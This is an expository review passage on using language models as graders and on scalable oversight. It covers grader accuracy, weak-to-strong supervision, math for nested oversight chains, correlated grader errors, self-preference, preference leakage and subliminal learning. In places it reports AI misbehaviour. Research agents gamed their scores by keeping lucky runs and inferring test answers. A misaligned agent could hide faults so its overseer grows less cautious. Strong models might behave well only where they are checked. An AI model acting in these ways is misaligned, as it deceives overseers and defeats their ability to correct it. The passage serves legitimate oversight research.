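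Lee and colleagues asked when a grader with the Rogan–Gladen correction does better than using the same number of human labels to mark answers directly. By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous replies, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task. The result applies only to that correction, and a tuned prediction-powered estimate might still have reduced the number of human labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) therefore treats the grader as a supplement to human ratings, and calculates how many of those ratings a study needs based on how well the model's ratings predict them.

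### How closely graders match experts

How much a grader can save depends on its accuracy, which varies widely with the task. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is a test for graders on which accuracy ranged from near chance to about 80%, according to Fiedler's summary. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine ways of reducing bias on five graders. The best combination, which used the fairly cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 71.0% agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method reached 69.5% at about fifteen times the cost.

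*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on 5,003 judgments drawn from nine sets of work that people had already marked. The table covers six of the nine sets. The first two mostly call for a yes or no, and the others for an exact level on a scale. The third column shows how often one human rater matched the average of the others.

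| Work | Three graders | Human rater | Baseline that ignores the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 76–79% | – | – |
| Chatbot replies on health | 70–80% | – | – |
| Essays by language learners | 14–30% | 51% | – |
| Whole dialogues | 47–57% | 65% | – |
| Long answers to readers' questions | 65–72% | 55% | 68% |
| Assistant replies | 39–55% | – | 60% |

The graders beat the human rater on long answers, but a baseline given only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer did about as well. On assistant replies, giving the same marks every time would have beaten all three. Part of the very poor essay result comes from severity, since the graders tended to mark lower than people did, and a company could correct for a steady difference of that kind. Perplexity's Decider, a model built to choose from a fixed list of verdicts, matched the essay labels up to 51% of the time,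 about as often as a human rater. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels on every set that used a scale, which is a reason not to treat a second grader as an independent check.

Expert work can be harder to grade. In the Polish study, none of the models passed the written part of the exam, and the grader, GPT-4o, often gave different marks from the official committee. This is evidence about one older grader on one exam, but the committee's marks were a demanding standard, and GPT-4o was given the official criteria.

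Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *EuroExec*, although they interpret it unfavourably. In more than 4,000 hours of work, 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks and marked six models' answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro then marked the same answers. On a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, the grader scored 0.47 to 0.51 against individual experts, while the experts scored 0.34 to 0.43 against each other.

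However, the grader exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point scale, it gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.54, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with their 3.04. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the high agreement is an artefact of these more extreme scores. But stretching the scores does not by itself change the order of the answers, so a simpler explanation is that individual experts score less consistently than the grader. The grader's average scores put all six models in the same order as the experts' did, so a company could have used it to pick the best one. A company checking whether Mistral Large averaged at least 3 out of 5 would have got the wrong answer.

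## Chains in which weaker models supervise stronger ones

When a new model is better than all of its developer's existing graders, something weaker has to supervise it. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies here, so using those graders to evaluate the new model cannot save much human labelling. In training, however, a model can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels and still end up better than the supervisor. If that worked reliably, each model could supervise a better one, and people would need to check only the first.

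### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models far more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
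3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

The outcome measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a student imitating its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

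Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The stronger models beat their weaker supervisors in almost every setting, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the supervisor's labels | Effect of adding models of intermediate size |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Small improvement |
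| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | Clear improvement |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10% | None |

The proposed explanation is that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its pretraining, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. It also has trouble copying a smaller model's mistakes. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the training rewarded agreement. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect with an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the added term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

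A student that trains for too long learns its supervisor's mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the two models were very different in size, accuracy often rose and then fell within the student's first pass through the data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a similar trade-off in a simple regression problem, where the student does best with a moderate number of labelled examples, enough to learn the pattern but too few to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and adds that the supervisor must be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

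*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a student model inherits only the supervisor's errors that it can represent. A less accurate supervisor may therefore be the better choice if the student filters out most of its errors. The gain from supervision also depends on how much the two models' knowledge differs.

The poor result on the chatbot task matters most for chains of vouchers, because a chain of supervisors needs students that judge well. The student in that task was learning to be a reward model, which has to judge the work of others (referral trust), whereas in chess it had to do well itself (performance trust). As a reward model, it recovered only a tenth of the gap. The data came from one company's chatbot and the models are now old, so the difference between the two tasks may not hold elsewhere.

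### Passing labels up through several models

Burns and colleagues also tested a chain in which the smallest model labelled data for a larger one, which labelled data for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. In chess, students recovered much of a small gap but little of a large one, so several small steps worked better than one big one. On the other tasks, the share recovered did not shrink as the gap grew, and smaller steps helped little.

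A chain passes on mistakes as well as knowledge, so it may help to discard doubtful labels before the next model learns from them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity at the end of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. They tested this on chess puzzles with a chain of Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often the largest model found the right move.

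| How the largest model learned | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Through the chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |
| From correct labels | 40.0% | – |

The chain added one point without the filter and four with it. The filtered result was also better than training on the same number of correct labels. The filter tended to pick easier puzzles, and some moves that the dataset counted as wrong were stronger than the listed ones, which makes this result less surprising. In another test, without the chain, the researchers kept the filter's choice of puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's. The largest model then scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% in the table. Most of the filter's benefit therefore came from choosing good puzzles.

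The filter needs correct labels of its own. For chess, it learned from puzzles with known solutions from the same source. Each new supervisor needed a new filter because its internal activity was different, so every step in the chain depended on correct labels. Filters also worked less well when the researchers moved them to another type of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Results also depended on the models used. In the OLMo 2 family, the largest student reached 41.5% with filtered labels, far below the 54.5% it reached with correct ones.

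A method that works on one dataset may also fail on another. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chatbot preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method carried over to mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew.

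The agents also gamed their scores by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, and by working out some of the test answers from changes in their scores. The researchers had not predicted any of this. They recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets, which is a reason to give the results on mathematics and code more weight than the 0.97.

A good average can hide the cases where a student fails. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors trained on unbalanced data, such as medical records that cover some groups of patients better than others. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about, which could backfire if the student is confidently wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) measures how many of a student's errors are made confidently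 on questions where the supervisor was unsure. It calls these errors "blind-spot deception", although counting them does not show intent to deceive. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a more serious concern from earlier research, that a strong model might behave as its supervisor expects wherever the supervisor can check, and misbehave elsewhere. More labels from the same supervisor would not reveal this.

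### Nested oversight

Nested oversight is meant for models that might try to outwit their overseers, which the student in these experiments did not try to do. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely such a chain is to succeed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

They treat each link as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. Each model has two Elo scores, a type of rating that comes from chess, with one score for each role. If the overseer's score is *G* and the overseen model's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

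*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

Skill at a game depends on general ability, but only within limits. A toddler who gets slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess, and two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, however clever they are. Engels and colleagues therefore use a line with a flat section at each end. For a model with general ability *g*, the score is

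- *E*₁ if *g* is at or below a lower threshold *g*₁;
- *E*₁ + α × (*g* − *g*₁) if *g* is between the thresholds;
- *E*₂ if *g* is at or above an upper threshold *g*₂.

The slope α is how many points of skill a model gains for each point of general ability. When language models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, their scores roughly followed this shape.

Now consider a chain of *n* links in which general ability rises by the same amount each time. Let γ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model. Let δ be the gap in skill at the game, which is the final model's score when overseen minus the first overseer's score when overseeing. If the first overseer's score is set at zero, the scores at link *k* are

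*G* = (*k* − 1) × *m*_G × γ/*n*

*H* = δ − *m*_H × γ + *k* × *m*_H × γ/*n*,

where *m*_G and *m*_H are the slopes for overseers and overseen models. Every link has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the links' probabilities. If both slopes are 1, the overseer's disadvantage is the same at every link and the product simplifies to

*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((δ − γ + γ/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

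The table applies this to a general gap of 500 and a skill gap of 300.

| Links | General gap at each link | Overseer's chance at each link | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 125 | 60.6% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

A second link helps because it halves the gap, which nearly triples the overseer's chance of winning at each link. Winning twice at 43% is slightly more likely than winning once at 15%. A third link raises the chance at each link only to 55%, which is too little to make up for having to win a third time. In this example, an overseer has a 200-point advantage over a model with the same general ability, so it wins 76% of the time. No link can do better than that, however small the gap, so the chance of winning at every link falls towards zero as the chain grows.

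This advantage over an equal determines whether nesting is worthwhile. Suppose the general gap is 300 and the skill gap is still 300, so the overseer has no advantage. One link succeeds 15% of the time, as before, but two links succeed only 9% of the time. If the general gap is 1,000 and the skill gap is still 300, the advantage is 700 points, and a chain of six links succeeds 76% of the time. A company that tested only its first overseer against the final model could not tell these cases apart, because the overseer would win 15% of the games in both.

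### Estimates from four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games. The table gives the chain's estimated success, with the best number of links, when the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
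| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program that contains a deliberate hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated story about an AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. All four estimates are also extrapolations. The researchers measured general ability by Chatbot Arena rating, and their models ranged from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. The results for a 400-point gap therefore depend on the fitted lines continuing in the same direction.

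The slopes are probably more useful than the percentages. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than the models they oversaw did, which favours longer chains as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, the overseen models gained more, but the more capable ones' faults were no harder to detect. They just more often produced a program that met the game's technical requirements, so the game partly measures ordinary programming skill.

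In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Debate result shows better oversight. The difficulty of the questions stayed the same, so the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. That advantage would disappear on questions too hard for the judge, which are the ones where people need oversight most.

### What the formula assumes

The formula, like the product rule for discounting trust, assumes that the links succeed or fail independently. In the two-link example, each link succeeds 43% of the time, which gives the estimate of 18% for the chain. The chain would succeed 43% of the time if the links always succeeded together, and never if the second link failed whenever the first succeeded. The games tested only one link at a time, so they provide no evidence about where in this range a real chain would fall.

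The opponents were also ordinary models that Engels and colleagues had prompted to work against the overseer. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused so often in Wargames that they left it out. A model that had become hostile during training might behave quite differently. The researchers would have liked to train such models, but they could not do so with the proprietary ones.

Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability because they reflect which replies users prefer. If a developer made a model much better at long, complicated tasks but no more pleasant to talk to, its rating might hardly change, and the formula would then understate how hard the model is to oversee.

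An even larger assumption is that a model becomes trustworthy when its overseer wins. Villagers win Mafia by exposing their opponent, which does not make the opponent trustworthy. For nested oversight to work, the overseer has to correct the stronger model or reject it until a better one is available, and the games include neither step. The formula includes the new overseer's skill, through the slope *m*_G, but not the chance that it is dishonest. If each win left an 80% chance that the overseen model was trustworthy, the success rates in the worked example would be 12.1%, 11.8% and 8.4% for one, two and three links, and the second link would no longer help.

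A company would also have to repeat the process as it built new models. If each repetition has a probability *p* of failing, and any failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure drops to one half after log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*) repetitions. At a failure rate of 1%, far lower than any in the table, this takes 69 repetitions.

*Scalable oversight* is the general name for methods that let people or weaker models supervise more capable ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited experiments but no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

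### When checking is easier than doing

An overseer does not always need to match the skill of the model it oversees. The clinic's staff can look up whether a billing code exists even if they could not have chosen the right code themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that a person accept a model's answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false answer. If that chance is at most 20% and the checks err independently, a false answer will pass four of them less than 0.2% of the time. Extra checks make the verdict safer because an answer must pass all of them. Extra links in nested oversight don't have this benefit, since one failed link is enough to ruin the chain.

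Extra judges help only if they can look at something new. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each judge in a stack sees only what the previous one passed on, later judges never have more detailed information than the first. Suppose model B invents a billing code in an insurance claim, and model A's report on B omits it. A second judge that reads only the report cannot find the invented code. It would need to see the claim itself or the insurer's reply.

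Several weak overseers can also restrain a stronger agent without understanding its plans. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, always give the agent a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The overseers score every action the agent is considering. An action's penalty, Δ, is the total difference between its scores and the scores for the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

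*U* − λ × Δ,

where *U* is the agent's own score for the action and λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system updates the level of caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target rate),

where η controls the size of the adjustment, and the loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it was safe. With a target rate of 5%, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it, so over time the system allows about one violation in 20 actions at most.

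Overman and Bayati tested this on coding tasks, using a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games with ethical choices. The violation rates closely matched their targets. The guarantee holds however situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. But it depends on someone noticing the violations. If the agent hides a fault in its code and nobody finds it, the system records a safe action and becomes less cautious. The guarantee also covers only the average rate, which is of little use when a single violation would be a disaster.

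People can be poor checkers once they have seen an answer. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, including in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also had GPT-4's suggestions about what to research, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Ten people who researched without AI help also scored 73%.

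Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They cite other research that found the same bias in language models, so replacing the freelancers with a model might not solve the problem. Checking work is also not always easier than doing it. Recchia and colleagues mention research in which models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could solve the programming problem themselves.

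Reading arguments for both possible answers may help people catch a model's mistakes. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned a chatbot before answering, and half of them read such arguments first. The arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but an exploratory analysis found that people who read them were more accurate than the others when the chatbot was wrong. Another precaution is to hide the first verdict from whoever rechecks the work, as *HealthAdminBench* did. This is less effective when the checker can guess the verdict, for instance because the model is known to be right most of the time.

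## When graders make the same mistakes

A second grader helps only if it catches bad claims that the first one passes. Suppose A passes 20% of bad claims, so the testing company adds another grader with the same false-pass rate and approves a claim only if both pass it. If the graders' mistakes are independent, 4% of bad claims will get past both. If both graders pass exactly the same bad claims, 20% will get through, the same as with A alone.

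Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates imply. A common measure is the correlation ρ between their mistakes, which is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. At ρ = 0.5, 12% of bad claims would get past both graders.

Correlated error is distinct from low accuracy. Two excellent graders can share all of their few mistakes, while two poor ones can each catch mistakes the other misses. Correlated error can arise without collusion or favouritism, but the results can look similar because a subject that makes the same mistakes as its grader will receive passes it doesn't deserve.

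### What a panel is worth

Suppose *n* graders vote on each item, and every pair of them has the same error correlation ρ. If the error in a single vote has variance σ², the error in the average vote has variance σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. A panel of *m* independent graders would have variance σ² / *m*. Setting these equal gives the number of independent graders that the panel is worth:

n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

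Nine graders with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent graders. Adding more would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this on a real panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation, independent graders with the same error rates reached about 94%.

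Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent graders would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Ambiguity explains only a little of the result. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and the majority of people may not always have been right, but n_eff was still just 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

On three other sets of questions, the panel was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 graders and did worse than its best member. A company may still have reason to use a panel, because it needs trusted labels to find out which grader is best, and Kohli cites earlier work in which panels beat their average member.

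### Why graders overrate models like themselves

Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

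When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the comparison with random choice makes this agreement look more surprising than it is. But the reason graders agree on a wrong answer makes no difference to someone relying on a panel.

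Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. More accurate models also did, even when their companies and architectures differed. The company's name can also be a poor guide to which models share mistakes. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

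They then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It overrated models from the same company or with the same architecture the most. The grader underrated models more accurate than itself, as in Dorner and colleagues' example of a reversed ranking.

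Such errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader passes every right answer. Agent D, which is unrelated to the grader, is right 70% of the time, and the grader passes 10% of its wrong answers. Agent B is a relative of the grader and is right 65% of the time, but the grader passes 30% of its wrong answers. Their scores are

D: 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.73

B: 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.755.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a real reversal of this kind. As the grader, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

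To test whether this was a general pattern, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they assign to each. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. On questions with four options, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 65% of questions. If the two models being compared have that accuracy and agree on 80% of questions, κ is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42.

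Nine graders, working without an answer key, then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Every grader gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, because the more accurate models were also more similar to the graders. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues call the effect affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. The same pattern can arise without any such preference if a grader makes the same mistakes as the model it is grading and so marks those answers correct.

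Similarity also limits what a student model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy. When the supervisor was right and a copy of the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 42% of the time, so it had picked up some knowledge that correct labels alone did not bring out. A chain of very similar models would have less of this knowledge to pass on.

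Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, graders will become more alike as the mistakes they need to catch become harder for people to see. The evidence is correlational because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

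### Self-preference: bias or deserved credit

A grader and the model it grades are most alike when a model grades its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly, which suggests that they favoured it because it was theirs. But a good model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures self-preference as the gap between the score a model gives its own answer and a separate estimate of the score that answer deserves.

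Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, programming and factual questions with checkable answers. They looked at cases in which exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but were generally more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

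Even that 86% may not be evidence of favouritism, because a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much less often the grader chose it. When they reran four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

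Some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen2.5 models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, although this comparison used only 50 examples. By contrast, GPT-4 was harsher on its own inferior news summaries than on those of other models.

Precise grading criteria do not remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, then checked their verdicts by running the code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. Part of this gap probably arises because GPT-5's own failures are on problems it could not solve, while many of a weaker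 model's failures are easy for GPT-5 to spot. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained when they controlled for difficulty. On HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Labels can create favouritism. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not influence the result. Self-preference disappeared when the graders did not know who had made a selection. When the researchers labelled selections of equal quality as the grader's own or as another's, scores went up or down with the label, even if it was false.

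The evidence suggests that some models favour their own work on some tasks, but that most of the measured self-preference arises because graders can't reliably judge answers to questions they got wrong themselves. For the clinic, this distinction matters mainly when choosing a remedy. Removing the author's name prevents favouritism based on labels, but a grader that makes the same mistake as the author will still pass it.

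### Bias inherited through training data

Using a different model as the grader may not prevent bias if the grader's text helped train the model being graded. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe how a grader can favour a model trained on its own writing or that of a closely related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

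The leakage score compares two graders' verdicts on the same pair of students. Suppose GPT-4o awards its own student 60% of contests with Gemini's student, while Gemini awards GPT-4o's student only 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average of the two, which is 50%. The same calculation for Gemini also gives 20%, and the leakage score is the average of these two results, 20%. A difference in the students' quality could not produce this score alone, because both graders judged the same answers.

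The table shows the average score for students built on Mistral 7B. The graders were all GPT or Gemini models, but not the same ones in every row.

| Relationship between the grader and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the grader's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
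| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second row is particularly relevant to chains because the bias survived an extra generation of training with little loss. But when the graders were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were close to zero for both kinds of student, so leakage does not always occur.

The graders' bias towards their students did not seem to come from recognising the students' text, since they were no better than chance at doing so. A small classifier could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time, so the training had left a detectable style. Rewriting the answers to remove style or formatting reduced the strongest leakage. Leakage grew steadily with the share of model-written training data, with no safe threshold. A testing company may have no way to learn that share, since most developers do not disclose their training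 data.

Some traits can pass through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they named subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
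3. Train a student, which starts as an identical copy of the teacher without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often answers "the cat", although a person reading the training data would find only numbers. Cloud and colleagues argue that because the two models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its weights towards the teacher's in other respects.

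Capabilities can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student built on the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers, though it remained far behind the teacher. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

Researchers still disagree about how much the effect depends on a shared origin. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists from small models whose histories they knew. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

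| Relationship between teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without a shared origin, but it is then usually very small. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, for any of three animals.

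The effect also depends on how developers train the student, but it isn't limited to one method. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and it largely vanished if the test began with different instructions from those used in training. They concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this conclusion is too strong. With about 26,000 number lists, a student trained in full named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for one with the smallest possible add-on. But full training also transferred the preference when the researchers supplied much more data, and Tang and colleagues found transfer under full training as well.

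These experiments show that filtering training data for visible signs of a trait does not reliably stop a model from passing it on, particularly when a company uses one version of a model to train the next. If the company then uses the older version to grade the newer one, the older version could miss a fault they share. However, the experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, and none shows a grader passing on its blind spots.

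### How much the remedies help

The most common remedy is to mix graders from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling data for online shopping, found a correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same family and 0.34 between graders from different families. By the formula for n_eff, nine graders from one family would be equivalent to 1.7 independent graders, and nine from different families would be equivalent to 2.4. The project's panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent graders, but it outperformed every individual grader.

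Kohli found a smaller benefit. The correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best grader from each of the seven families reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 to 1.93. The reliable methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a simulated independent panel, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

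Mixed panels are more useful against self-preference, because most members are unrelated to the model being graded. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The quality of the graders mattered more than the number of families.

Different kinds of checkers can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three ordinary language models with two decision models, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, which return only probabilities, without explanation. They took Jev's 84 most confident mistakes, 12 from each of seven sets of work, and looked at how the language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

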